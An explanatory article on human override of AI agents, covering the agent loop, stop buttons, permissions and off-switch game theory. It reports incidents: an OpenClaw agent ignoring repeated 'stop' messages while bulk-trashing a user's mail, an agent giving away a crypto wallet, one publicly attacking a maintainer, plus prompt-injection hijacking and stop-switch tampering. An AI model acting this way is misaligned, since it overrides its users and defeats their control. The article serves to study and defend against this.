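# Human override of software agents: switching an agent on and off and protecting it from tampering

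## What a software agent is, and what it means to override one

A software agent is a computer program that pursues a task for a user over several steps and acts on other systems along the way, such as by sending messages, buying things, or changing or deleting files. A plain chatbot only displays text for someone to read and act on, whereas an agent may have sent an email before the user looks at the screen again. Overriding an agent means pausing, redirecting or stopping it, or reversing what it has done.

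Most current agents are built around a large language model, an AI system that learned to produce text from a great deal of existing text. Reed Smith's *Interagency AI agent guidance*, a law firm's summary of official advice, gives examples of what such agents do: write and edit files, fill in forms and press buttons. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) reported in May 2026 that agents were increasingly part of mission-critical environments. CISA and five partner agencies were wary of this. Their joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), suggests that organisations also consider reducing or dropping low-value repetitive work, since that may carry less risk than giving it to an agent.

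### From a request to an act

Ines, an invented user, is a self-employed designer. Her assistant has access to her mailbox, her files and a payment card with a limit of €2,000 a month. She asks it to book a train to Lyon on Thursday for less than €120 and to tell her client when she will arrive. The assistant then works in a loop. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains this loop for programmers, and Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes it in much the same way for OpenAI's coding agent Codex.

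1. The agent program, meaning the ordinary software around the model, puts Ines's request into a block of text (the prompt), along with general instructions and a list of tools. A tool is any function or service the program can call, such as searching a mailbox or making a payment.
2. The model receives the prompt and returns text. This is either a final answer or a structured request that names a tool and the details to use: search the mailbox for the client's last message, say.
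3. The agent program runs the tool. It uses Ines's credentials for this, the passwords, keys or tokens that open her accounts.
4. The program adds the result, here the text of the client's message, to the prompt and sends the whole thing back to the model.
5. The model returns another request or an answer, and the loop goes round until a reply contains no request for a tool.

Everything Ines could want to control happens in step 3. As Anthropic puts it, "The model never runs anything on its own." If the model writes a valid request to pay a stranger €1,900 but the agent program does not run it, no money moves. The model does not need the card number, because it receives only a description of the payment tool and any result the program returns.

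So it helps to ask whether a proposed control changes the text sent to the model or the program that carries out the model's requests. Codex has both kinds. Its program sends the model a message about which folders it may write to and when to ask the user for permission. A sandbox (a closed-off environment) also restricts the files and network connections that a command can reach. The message makes bad requests less likely, and the sandbox can block those the model still makes. But Bolin points out that the sandbox covers only the command tool that Codex supplies, and that tools from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

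Codex also replaces a conversation with a shorter version when it grows too long for the model, so a spending limit that Ines typed two hours ago may remain only in condensed form. A limit set inside the payment tool stays the same when the conversation is condensed.

The model and the program are not always cleanly separated. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, in a loop that can run several searches before returning anything to the customer's program. Ines's program then cannot block the second search after seeing the first. Tools that run code are a more serious worry, because an agent with unrestricted access to the computer where its own program runs could request changes to the software that should be checking its requests. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues that nobody should build systems that write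 and execute their own code beyond predefined constraints, because they could override human control. Even if one doesn't accept that whole position, the agent program protects the user only as long as the model's requests cannot rewrite it.

An agent can also act quickly. Bolin notes that one could make hundreds of tool calls in response to a single message. Suppose each round of Ines's assistant takes five seconds. If something causes it to make a €40 purchase every round, it will spend her €2,000 in 50 rounds, or a little over four minutes.

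### User, deployer, provider, third party

Ines is the user, the person the agent acts for. The deployer is the organisation that sets the agent up and runs it, and the provider is the company that supplies the model or the finished agent. Everyone else is a third party, including her client, the railway company, a stranger who writes to her, and an attacker.

One person or company can hold several of these roles. If Ines runs the agent program on her own laptop, she is her own deployer and can always close the program. If she subscribes to a web service, the company that runs it is the deployer and perhaps also the provider. She then depends on whatever button the company gives her to stop the agent.

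The user also depends on the provider's motives. Stalder (2000), in *Intelligent Agents*, warned that an agent stays within limits chosen by its developers, whose interests may differ from the user's. His example was the video recorder. Manufacturers could easily have built one that skipped advertisements, but they didn't want to hurt the broadcasters' business. A provider that earns money from usage might also be reluctant to offer an easy off switch.

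Third parties matter because of step 4, where whatever they write to Ines can end up in the prompt next to her own instructions. This allows prompt injection, in which content the agent reads contains hidden instructions and the model follows them as if the user had given them.

### Approving, pausing, redirecting, stopping and reversing

To someone building a software agent, "human control" means at least five things, though people tend to speak of it as one. Each requires something different of the agent program.

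| What the user does | What the agent program does | Ines's trip |
|---|---|---|
| Approves | Holds a request until she answers, then runs it or drops it | She sees a fare of €94 and allows the payment |
| Pauses | Sends nothing further to the model and keeps the record of the task | She wants to check the date with her client |
| Redirects | Adds a new instruction to the record and carries on | The meeting has moved to Friday |
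| Stops | Ends the task and runs no more tools | The client cancels |
| Reverses | Undoes earlier acts, where other systems allow it | She gets a refund on the ticket |

Approval differs from the other four because it comes before the act, while the agent waits and there is nothing yet to override. The other four make up what *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls interruptibility, the ability of human operators to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point. The paper also recommends that developers provide a range of steps, from slowing an agent down, through pausing and isolating it, to ending it completely. A kill switch, which ends an agent's activity at once whatever it is doing, is at the far end of that range.

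Pausing an agent between rounds is fairly easy. Codex sends the model the entire history each time rather than relying on the server to remember the conversation. An agent that works this way can be saved as a record and resumed an hour or a week later, although the train may have sold out by then. Pausing in the middle of step 3 is harder, because the payment may already be on its way to the bank.

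Stopping an agent does not reverse what it has already done. If Ines stops her assistant just after it has paid for a ticket to Lyon, she still owns the ticket, and if the client has read a message it sent, she can at best send a correction. The *Singapore Consensus* gives the job of reverting an agent's effects to whoever controls the environment in which it runs, which may be the deployer, the platform provider or both. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard of June 2022, which *The Law of Stop* (2026) quotes, had already separated the two tasks. It has developers describe both a rollback plan and their support for turning features off, along with how long each takes to reach every endpoint. Those times would be useful to Ines, who has four minutes before her card is empty.

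### What writers on agents asked for in the 1990s

Almost none of these demands are new. In *How Might People Interact with Agents*, first published in 1994, Norman (1997) thought the main difficulties would be social. People had to feel in control and be confident that an agent would take no expensive or unwanted action without explicit permission, and that they could always trace and undo what it had done. Norman admitted that nobody yet knew how to provide this. He expected users to want a report of every action at first and later find the reports annoying, but never give up the option, much as people like being able to check their bank statements even though they seldom find an error.

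The literature of the time does not consistently distinguish feeling in control from being in control. Pattie Maes, who built agents at the MIT Media Lab, wanted users to have both. In *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997), a debate with the interface researcher Ben Shneiderman, she held that users may hand over tasks but "must never feel out of control", and that they must be able to bypass the agent. Her group's marketplace, Kasbah, is an example of what she had in mind. A user selling a second-hand CD told the agent to ask $12, accept no less than $9 and finish within two months, and the agent haggled within those limits.

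Shneiderman objected that talk of intelligent, autonomous agents encourages people to blame the computer when a programmer or an operator is at fault. He also warned that in an emergency people can't solve problems and can only do what they have rehearsed, which matters for the design of a stop button. Maes agreed that people should answer for their agents. But she had deliberately worked on applications where mistakes, such as suggesting the wrong web page, do little harm, because she believed it would be very hard to make agents that always do the right thing. Mistakes by an assistant with a payment card can do more harm, so her reason for being less worried doesn't apply to it.

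Nwana (1996), in *Some General Issues and the Future of Agents*, imagined coming home to find that a Kasbah agent had negotiated for and bought a used car, and asked how to keep an agent from getting out of control and running up a huge credit card bill. The Dutch and Ontario privacy authorities took up the question in a joint study, *Intelligent Software Agents* (Borking, van Eck and Siepel, 1999). The study borrows a story about Bruce, a digital assistant who reads his user Hava's mail, keeps her diary and buys cinema tickets with her VISA number. He picks a film that is too violent for her and has to exchange the tickets. In the evening Hava switches off the computer, which also switches off Bruce. The study warns that a user who delegates tasks to an agent loses control over a considerable part of what it does. It recommends logs that the user can review and a fixed range of permitted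 activities, with the agent required to refer anything outside that range to the user.

Most of this was advice, but General Magic built some of it into a product. In its Telescript system, agents were programs that travelled between computers to shop or make bookings, and each carried a permit. *More crypto in real life* (1994), a mailing-list post, explains that the permit capped an agent's lifetime, size and total use of resources, partly so that a badly programmed agent could not "run away" at its user's expense. According to White's *Mobile Agent White Paper* (1996), the system blocked an agent that tried an instruction outside its permit and destroyed one that tried to exceed its lifetime or allowance. The agent's owner, the place it was visiting and the surrounding region could each issue a permit, and the agent could do only what all of them allowed. Because a hard cut-off in the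 middle of an errand causes its own problems, White's sample shopping agent limits itself to 90 per cent of its permitted time and computation, which leaves it enough to return home.

Telescript's limits would still be useful to Ines, but the likely source of trouble has changed. A Telescript agent followed a programmer's code, so if it went out of control, the cause was a bug or a malicious author. Ines's assistant gets its next step from a model whose prompt includes other people's emails. Norman came close to foreseeing this. After watching a demonstration of an agent that arrived by mail and asked permission to search the recipient's address book, he wondered what would happen if such a request were deceptive.

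### Why switching off and tampering are one subject

Decades after that debate, Maes told Rogers, in *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?*, that people can still easily trick agents. Suppose a line hidden in an email tricks Ines's assistant into forwarding her contracts to a stranger. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* describes how an attacker can use information stolen this way to damage the user's reputation or finances and to find more people to attack. A stop button is valuable here because Ines can press it as soon as she notices something is wrong, without knowing how the attacker got in or even being sure that there is one.

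An attacker who understands this has good reason to target the button. Disabling it keeps a hijacked agent running, and pressing it can also do harm if Ines relies on the assistant to send a bid before a deadline. Someone who can impersonate Ines might switch the assistant back on after she has gone to bed. Borking and colleagues already listed the "spoofing" of a user or her agent by fraudsters among the things to guard against.

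How the switch works therefore matters as much as whether there is one. If Ines stops her assistant by emailing it, anyone who can fake her address can stop it too. If she types "stop" into the conversation and relies on the model to comply, anyone who has hijacked the model can make it ignore her. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines interruptibility to include resistance to tampering by the agent, and asks developers to build shutdown and override outside the agent's reasoning loop, as privileges of the system the agent runs on.

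## Why the user should decide when an agent runs

Somebody has to hold those privileges, and for a personal assistant the obvious candidate is the user. The reasons vary in strength, and most of them depend on how good the user's judgment is. A little game theory helps show how much they depend on it.

### Borrowed authority

Ines's assistant acts entirely on credentials she lent it. The law has long dealt with human agents in this position. In common-law countries, a person who appoints an agent can generally withdraw the agent's authority at any time, even after promising in a contract not to. The person may owe the agent compensation, but the agent can no longer rightfully act for them. The main exception is authority the agent holds as security, such as for a debt. A supplier who hasn't heard of the withdrawal may still be able to hold the person to a deal the agent makes afterwards.

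A program isn't a legal person, so these rules don't apply to it directly. In *The Law of Stop*, law professor Oren Perez found that scholars who apply agency law to AI agents have not yet treated stopping as a separate subject. But the rationale for the rules still applies, because someone other than the agent always bears the consequences. In *Liability for Autonomous Agent Design*, Heckman and Wobbrock (1999) reported that defences such as "but my agent did it" had not succeeded in court. They expected users to blame the designers instead.

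People who deal with someone else's agent also need someone to be able to stop it. In February 2026 an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that people install on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps, proposed a change to the charting software matplotlib. When the volunteer maintainer Scott Shambaugh turned it down, the agent replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows such cases on his blog, couldn't tell whether the agent's owner was paying attention. Shambaugh had to ask the anonymous owner in public to get in touch, which the owner eventually did. Some readers doubted that the agent had acted on its own, but either way Shambaugh couldn't switch it off.

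Ines's assistant acts on authority borrowed from her, so she has a right to stop it for good reasons or bad ones. That doesn't mean she will use the right well.

### The OpenClaw inbox

The best-known case of a user trying to stop a personal agent also dates from February 2026. Summer Yue, a director at Meta who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), asked OpenClaw to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it to do nothing until she said so. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the program had to condense the conversation, and by her account the instruction to wait was lost. The agent then began clearing out her mail.

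In a screenshot that Willison describes, Yue asked from her phone at 6:00 pm what the agent was doing. She told it not to do that at 6:01, then wrote "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands. A comment in one of them called it the "nuclear option", which meant trashing everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. Yue ran to the Mac mini that was running the agent. In a message to the agent quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she wrote that she couldn't get it to stop until she had killed all the processes on the machine.

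Accounts of the damage differ. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes the agent only as attempting to delete emails. LatestLY quotes the agent's message that it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails". Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so Yue may have recovered them, and none of these accounts establishes that she lost any permanently.

The cause is not entirely settled either. Yue blamed the condensing of the conversation, but according to LatestLY, the agent wrote that it remembered her rule and had broken it. A model's explanation of its earlier behaviour is just more generated text, and Yue's version fits better with how such programs work.

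The program's code suggests why her messages had no effect. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a change made around that time, shows that the program had previously halted a run only if it received "/stop" or one of six words on its own: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit or interrupt. None of Yue's four messages matched, so the program would have passed them to the model as ordinary conversation. The new list includes "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything", and the release notes from OpenClaw (2026) add "do not do that". This explanation is inferred from the code, and Yue did not report it, but if it is right, the single word "stop" would have worked at 6:00. Even now, according to OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, a message outside the list by default only steers a run that is under way. To end processes the agent has started in the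 background, users have to ask the agent itself.

Fortune (2026) reported that Yue called it a "rookie mistake". That seems harsh, since she had tested the agent first, noticed the problem while it was happening, and was close enough to run to the computer. Ines might be on the train to Lyon and unable to reach hers.

### Speed, lasting damage and drift

Yue's four messages span three minutes. At five seconds a round, Ines's assistant would complete 36 rounds in that time, and if she looks at her phone every 15 minutes, it would complete 180 between looks. Many agents together can produce far more than anyone can follow. *The Law of Stop* reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents under test exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a message board they had set up themselves. At ten seconds a message, a person would need more than 190 hours to read them all.

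If the agent is too fast for Ines to follow, she will often press the stop button too late. The agent's speed is therefore a better reason to let her decide beforehand when it may start and at which points it has to wait for her.

Where the agent should wait for the user depends largely on what she can undo. She can restore an email from the trash. Futurism's *Safety Last* describes a researcher in OpenAI's Codex group whose OpenClaw agent had its own X account and cryptocurrency wallet. He says he lost $450,000 because the agent gave all its tokens to a stranger who begged for money. Nobody can recall a completed cryptocurrency transfer unless the recipient agrees to send the money back, so stopping the agent a second later would have saved only whatever was left in the wallet.

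Small deviations are harder to see. If each step of a task is right 99 per cent of the time and nothing catches the errors, the chance of completing 50 steps without an error is about 61 per cent (0.99^50), and for 200 steps it is 13 per cent. Real agents can do better because they sometimes correct their mistakes, or worse because one mistake can lead to another. Yue's screenshot includes a search limited to 20 messages as well as a plan to keep looping until everything old was gone. A user who checks only the latest step may think it follows sensibly from the one before, so it helps if she can pause the agent and compare its work with her original request.

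Tampering is another reason the user should decide when an agent runs. Heckman and Wobbrock imagined a desktop agent that deletes old files on request. A hacker alters one of the user's commands so that it would delete everything, and the agent refuses to run it. The hacker then installs a new program that does the same damage under the harmless name "save", and the agent accepts the command. An agent in this position has followed its safeguard and has no sign that anything is wrong, so it can't be the one to decide whether it should keep running.

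### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez's data in *The Law of Stop* give Ines little reason to hope that somebody else would step in if her assistant went badly wrong. The data come from the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalogue of reported harms and near harms involving AI. Perez took the 1,480 incidents recorded by May 2026, used 80 to develop a coding scheme, and had two models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400 independently. Perez then excluded 187 incidents in which the AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

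In 972 of these, or 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. Perez did not count an apology, a later fix, or a withdrawal after the harm was complete as a stop. Of the 241 stops, 76 were decisions by private organisations, such as a developer withdrawing its product. Government bodies ordered 58, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off another 34. Only 32 were technical stops inside the system, which is what most people picture as a "kill switch". None of these categories obviously fits a private person who shuts down her own agent.

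Perez also asked what would have been needed in the 972 incidents without a stop. Stopping was possible in principle in all of them. In 340, a stop was available but nobody used it. The other 632 lacked one, and in 506 of those the missing element was legal or institutional authority rather than technology. For agentic systems, which here include self-driving cars and patrolling robots, the missing element was mostly technology.

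| Type of system | Incidents | Share stopped | Stop possible but missing | Technology was the missing part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not agentic | 883 | 18% | 538 | 71 (13%) |
| Assists a human decision | 210 | 23% | 59 | 25 (42%) |
| Agentic | 120 | 32% | 35 | 30 (86%) |

The last row is the relevant one for Ines, but it is based on few cases. Of the 30 technical gaps, 15 concern vehicles, eight concern robots and only six concern software agents. These figures also imply that in roughly 47 of the 82 agentic incidents where nobody stopped the system, people had a way to stop it but didn't use it.

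The data have other weaknesses, most of which Perez points out. The database contains only reported incidents, and a stop that prevented harm is unlikely to make the news, so 80 per cent is not an estimate for AI use in general. In 80 per cent of incidents, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60 per cent. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.46 and 0.32 for these two questions. It tends to be low when most cases fall into one category, as they do here. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder or higher-stakes incidents on which the models had agreed and changed the coding of five. There is no agreement figure for the split between legal and technical gaps.

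That split also depends on Perez's convention of counting harm from AI-generated content, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap. Perez also records that nobody can reliably screen such content in advance, and giving that more weight would move many of the 506 cases into the technical column. The agentic row would hardly change because it has only five legal gaps. However, the classification by autonomy was among the least reliable in the study.

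The data doesn't include Yue's case, because the AI Incident Database added it only in June 2026, but it does show who stopped other systems. Companies, regulators and courts tend to act on systems that affect many people, and they need time. Microsoft was quick when it took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016, but a day would be far too slow for Ines's card, and no regulator will be watching it.

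### What waiting for the user is worth

Suppose, then, that the agent can wait for Ines before it acts. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when this is worthwhile. In their game a robot is considering an act that has value U for a human. U is positive if she would be glad of the act and negative if she would regret it. The human's choices depend on U, while the robot has only probabilities for it. The robot moves first and has three options:

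- It acts at once, without giving her a chance to stop it, which is worth U.
- It switches itself off, which is worth 0.
- It proposes the act and waits. She then either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

A rational human lets the act go ahead if U is positive and presses the switch if U is negative. Waiting therefore yields the larger of U and 0, so its expected value is E[max(U, 0)]. Because max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, waiting is worth at least as much on average as acting or switching off. It is worth strictly more if U could be either positive or negative.

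Waiting can help because her choice carries information about U. If the switch flipped at random, waiting could never beat the better of the other two options.

Say the assistant is about to buy Ines a non-refundable ticket. With probability 0.9 she wants the ticket and it is worth +10 to her, and with probability 0.1 the meeting has moved and it is worth −40. Buying at once has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5. If the assistant asks first and Ines always chooses correctly, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, so asking her adds 4.

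But people make mistakes. If Ines rejects good tickets and approves bad ones at the same rate e, waiting is worth 9(1 − e) − 4e, or 9 − 13e. This is more than 5 only if e is below 4/13, or about 0.31. Above that rate, the assistant would serve her better by buying the ticket without waiting.

The threshold depends heavily on how bad a bad purchase is:

| Value of a bad purchase | Buying at once | Waiting | Waiting is the best option if e is below | Otherwise the best option is to |
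|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 (cheap to reverse) | 8.5 | 9 − 9.5e | 0.05 | buy at once |
| −40 | 5 | 9 − 13e | 0.31 | buy at once |
| −400 (ruinous) | −31 | 9 − 49e | 0.18 | leave the agent off |

If Ines can return the ticket for a small fee, it is hardly worth the agent asking her before it buys unless she is almost always right. But if a wrong purchase would be ruinous, a user who often makes mistakes should avoid using the agent for that task altogether rather than let it buy without asking.

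Wrongly rejecting a good ticket and wrongly approving a bad one also have different costs. If the user rejects good tickets at rate f and approves bad ones at rate m, waiting is better than buying at once when 9f + 4m is less than 4. A user who approves everything (f = 0, m = 1) gets the same result as if the assistant had never asked, apart from her wasted time. A user who rejects every bad ticket (m = 0) can also reject up to 44 per cent of the good ones and still do better than if the assistant had bought at once.

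Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made a more favourable assumption, that mistakes become rarer as more is at stake. They also found that the case for waiting gets weaker as the robot becomes more confident. In the ticket example, if the assistant puts the chance of a good purchase at 0.99 instead of 0.9, waiting is better only if Ines errs less than about 4 per cent of the time. If that confidence is misplaced, the assistant would bypass a user who was right to object. Making the robot less certain than its evidence warrants doesn't solve this, because it makes the robot less useful, especially when it has many options to choose from.

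*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two further reasons why an agent might not defer. It might not value learning what the human wants, and even if it does, it might not be certain that it will learn her actual preferences from her choice.

So the game doesn't show that agents will accept being switched off. We have no reason to think Ines's assistant calculates E[max(U, 0)], and a hijacked assistant may be pursuing someone else's interests. The result is more useful to the assistant's designer, who has to decide where it must wait. The payoffs are Ines's, so she benefits from waiting whether the agent program makes the assistant wait or the model chooses to.

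### When a stop costs more than it saves

In the ticket example, each good purchase that Ines wrongly rejects costs her 10. Needless stops can cost much more. *The Law of Stop* recounts that on 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Full access returned on 1 July. Anthropic maintained that nobody had shown any harm. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, told Hall that companies have little incentive to use a kill switch, even where building one is trivial, because of the competitive and operational costs of a shutdown.

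This is a good argument for letting the user decide, at least for a personal agent. If Ines stops her assistant for no reason, she is the one who misses the cheap fare, whereas a provider or a government that switches it off leaves her with the loss. The argument also supports reducing the harm a mistaken stop does. Suppose a wrongly rejected purchase is only paused, and she loses 2 from the delay instead of 10. Waiting is then worth 9 − 5.8e, and is better than buying at once as long as she is wrong less than 69 per cent of the time.

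Dependence is a more serious objection. Someone who can't see well may rely on an agent to read her post and pay her bills, and stopping it at the wrong moment could mean an unpaid electricity bill. Her dependence makes a stop more harmful, but it isn't evidence of poor judgement, and taking the decision away from her would make her more dependent still. She needs another way to get the bill paid while the agent is off. The case for leaving the decision to the user alone is much weaker when other people depend on the agent. If a housing association's agent handles repair requests from 500 tenants, most of the harm from stopping it falls on the tenants rather than on the employee who runs it.

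Finally, the user may judge worse than the machine. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. They add that this wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) argues more generally that when the human is less than perfectly rational, a robot that acts on its own estimate of her preferences can do better than one that obeys blindly. But the estimate has to be good. If the robot's model leaves out something she cares about, the robot will obey less than it should.

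The agent may also know things that the user doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has code to delete some files. The code works on either the old or the new version of the user's operating system, with equal probability. Only the assistant knows which version the code works on, and only the user knows which version she runs.

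| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| User has the old system | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| User has the new system | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the user's best policy is to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, which is worth 1 on average. If the assistant runs old code without asking and waits only with new code, the average rises to 1.75. Even a perfectly rational user can therefore gain from an assistant that sometimes bypasses her.

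The example depends on the assistant asking for approval without revealing which code it has. If it tells her, she can make the right choice in all four cases, and the average rises to 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that the human can safely have the final say if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed. Partial communication is less reliable and can even make it optimal for the assistant to defer less often. A request for approval should therefore include whatever the agent knows that could change the answer, such as that Ines's ticket is non-refundable.

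Ines will always know some things that the assistant doesn't. The assistant is probably better than she is at comparing forty train fares, but if her client has just phoned to cancel the meeting, only she knows there is no longer any reason to buy a ticket.

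## Starting an agent and keeping it in view

Ines's assistant can buy a ticket to a cancelled meeting only while it is running. Before anyone designs a stop button, someone has to decide what may start the assistant and how Ines will know that it has started.

### Off or on by default

Microsoft ships Windows with its agent features off. Copilot Actions, which lets Microsoft's assistant work in a person's apps and files, stays off until someone turns on a setting called "Experimental agentic features" (Microsoft, *Securing AI agents on Windows*, 2025). Only an administrator can turn it on, and it then applies to everyone who uses the computer (Microsoft, *Experimental Agentic Features*, 2025). On a shared computer, someone else may therefore have turned the setting on, but each user still has to give Copilot a task.

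Turning the setting on used to give agents read and write access to six personal folders, including Documents and Downloads. In preview versions from December 2025, Windows asks before an agent opens these folders, and the user can choose "allow always", "ask every time" or "never allow" for each agent. This is an improvement because someone willing to try an agent may not want to give it access to all her documents.

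By contrast, Mozilla's Firefox browser offers generative AI features, such as page translation and a sidebar chatbot, unless the user blocks them. Since February 2026, users have been able to block them all with a single switch. According to Mozilla's *Block generative AI features with Firefox AI controls*, the switch will also block future features, and the user can still unblock individual ones. Most of these features only produce text for the user to read, so having them on by default does little harm.

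Neither switch covers the whole computer. Mozilla warns that browser extensions can keep using outside AI services. The Windows setting controls the accounts and workspaces that Windows provides for agents, but a program that Ines installs herself, such as OpenClaw, can run without them.

An agent with a payment card should be off by default, because many people never open the settings and so keep the default. They miss some convenience if the agent is off, but someone like Ines could lose up to €2,000 a month if it is on, through a program she never chose to run.

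### Permission for one task and standing permission

Ines can give the agent permission for a single task, such as booking Thursday's train, and that permission ends with the task. She can also give standing permission, which lets the agent start or act without asking again, for instance to pay her phone bill every month. Someone has to remember to withdraw a standing permission.

OpenClaw's version is the standing order, which *Standing orders* describes as "permanent operating authority". Each order sets out what the agent may do, what triggers it, which acts need approval and when the agent should stop and ask. The list is sensible, but the orders are only text in the prompt, so the tools must also enforce any important limits. In one of OpenClaw's sample orders, the owner reviews every social media post for the first 30 days, after which the agent gains standing approval without any further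 action by the owner.

If a permission expires unless Ines renews it, the job stops when she does nothing. If she stops needing a job on a random day and forgets about it, a 30-day expiry ends it after another 15 days on average, while a job with no expiry could run for years.

The drawback is that twenty permissions that expire monthly produce 240 renewal requests a year, and Ines would soon approve them without reading them. If the 15 least risky permissions, such as reading her calendar, last a year and only the five that involve money expire monthly, she would get 75 a year. Each request should show what the job has done since the last renewal. The agent program has to enforce the expiry date, and only Ines should be able to extend it. Otherwise a hijacked model could keep renewing its own permission.

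Current products do little of this. Microsoft lists "time bound" privileges among its principles, but none of its three folder choices has an end date. OpenClaw uses a very short expiry only when an administrator asks the agent to change a scheduled job. The permission to make that change works once and lapses after 60 seconds, according to OpenClaw's *Manage automations*. The jobs themselves last much longer. OpenClaw's release notes, *v2026.8.1*, state that a recurring job switches itself off after ten failures in a row. A job that keeps succeeding at something Ines no longer wants will never reach that limit.

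### Starting by command, schedule or incoming message

Ines can start her assistant herself, or she can set it to start at a certain time or in response to an outside event. Current products offer all three options. For example, Anthropic's *Set up routines* describes how a team can have the company's assistant, Claude, work on a schedule or watch a chat channel.

A user who starts the assistant by command knows that it is running. With a schedule she may not, so she needs to understand what she is agreeing to. OpenClaw handles this well. Before its agent creates a job from a repeated request, it restates the schedule and the task in plain words, because few people can check a line of scheduling code. It then runs the job once straight away so that the user can see the result. OpenClaw's *How automations work* stresses that this is a real run with real delivery, which is fine for a news summary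 but means that testing a job that pays an invoice will actually pay it.

An incoming message is the riskiest way to start an agent, because the sender chooses when the agent runs and writes part of its prompt. A stranger could message Ines at 11 pm and set her assistant working for eight hours while she sleeps, which is 5,760 rounds at five seconds each. He could also start it 300 times by sending 300 messages, or try different wordings and learn from the replies which ones work. His control is only partial, since the program's settings still limit which tools the assistant can use.

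If the assistant instead reads new mail once a day at 8 am, the stranger's messages still reach the model, but they arrive in one run, when Ines is at her desk.

The sender doesn't have to be malicious. If the assistant answers every new message and a client has an out-of-office reply turned on, the two programs can keep triggering each other all weekend.

OpenClaw has several protections against unwanted starts. Its watcher for ordinary mailboxes is off by default, accepts mail only from listed senders, and checks that the sender's address is genuine. A message that passes these checks starts a restricted agent that reads mail. OpenClaw's *Gmail PubSub triggers* recommends setting up a similar agent before connecting a Gmail account. The sender list doesn't help if someone has broken into a client's mailbox, and it shuts out new clients, whom a freelancer needs. Ines could let known clients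 start the assistant and leave everyone else's mail for the morning run.

### Making "off" last

People who want a program to stop often close it or restart the computer. For an agent with scheduled jobs, that may achieve very little. OpenClaw stores its schedules in a database so that they survive a restart, which is what Ines wants for a reminder and not what she wants for a job she is trying to get rid of. The effect depends on which control she uses:

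| What Ines does in OpenClaw | What can still start the agent later |
|---|---|
| Presses Stop during a scheduled run | The job's next scheduled run |
| Deletes the conversation in which she set up the job | The job, which carries on |
| Archives that conversation | Other jobs; those tied to the conversation stay off even if she restores it |
| Disables the job | Other jobs and incoming events |
| Switches off the scheduler | Manual starts and incoming events |
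| Kills the program in the middle of a scheduled run | The schedule after a restart, often with one retry of the interrupted run |

Under its current rules, OpenClaw treats a scheduled job that is killed mid-run as an accident. If the job had not yet delivered its result, OpenClaw normally tries it once more after the restart. It treats pressing Stop as a decision and does not retry the run. Summer Yue killed every process on her Mac mini to save her inbox, but the retry rule would not have applied because hers was not a scheduled job. If a Gmail account is connected, OpenClaw also restarts the mail watcher every time the program starts, unless the user has opted out.

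Most of these rules have reasons behind them. OpenClaw warns users that jobs may continue after they delete a conversation, and it creates new jobs switched on because a job waiting for a confirmation that never comes would fail unnoticed. But a frightened user won't remember six rules. She needs one switch that the program checks before every start, whether she, a timer or an email triggers it. The program should save the switch's position to disk, and only the user should be able to turn the switch back on.

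Updates can also undo a user's choice. Mozilla promises in *AI controls are coming to Firefox* that a user's AI settings will stay in place across updates, and OpenClaw keeps disabled jobs disabled when it converts them to a new format. Settings that the user never chose are more likely to change. In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default for new sessions of its coding agent Claude Code on most plans. Instead of asking the user to approve actions one by one, the program now uses an automatic check that lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users who had set a default kept it, but those who had relied on the old default without choosing it were moved to the new one. A program should therefore record whether an agent is off because Ines turned it off or only because it was off by default, and no update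 should override her decision.

### What the user needs to see

To stop her assistant in time, Ines has to know that it is running, what it is doing and what it will do next. The agent program or the operating system should provide this information, because the model's output may indicate that it has finished while the program is still running a tool.

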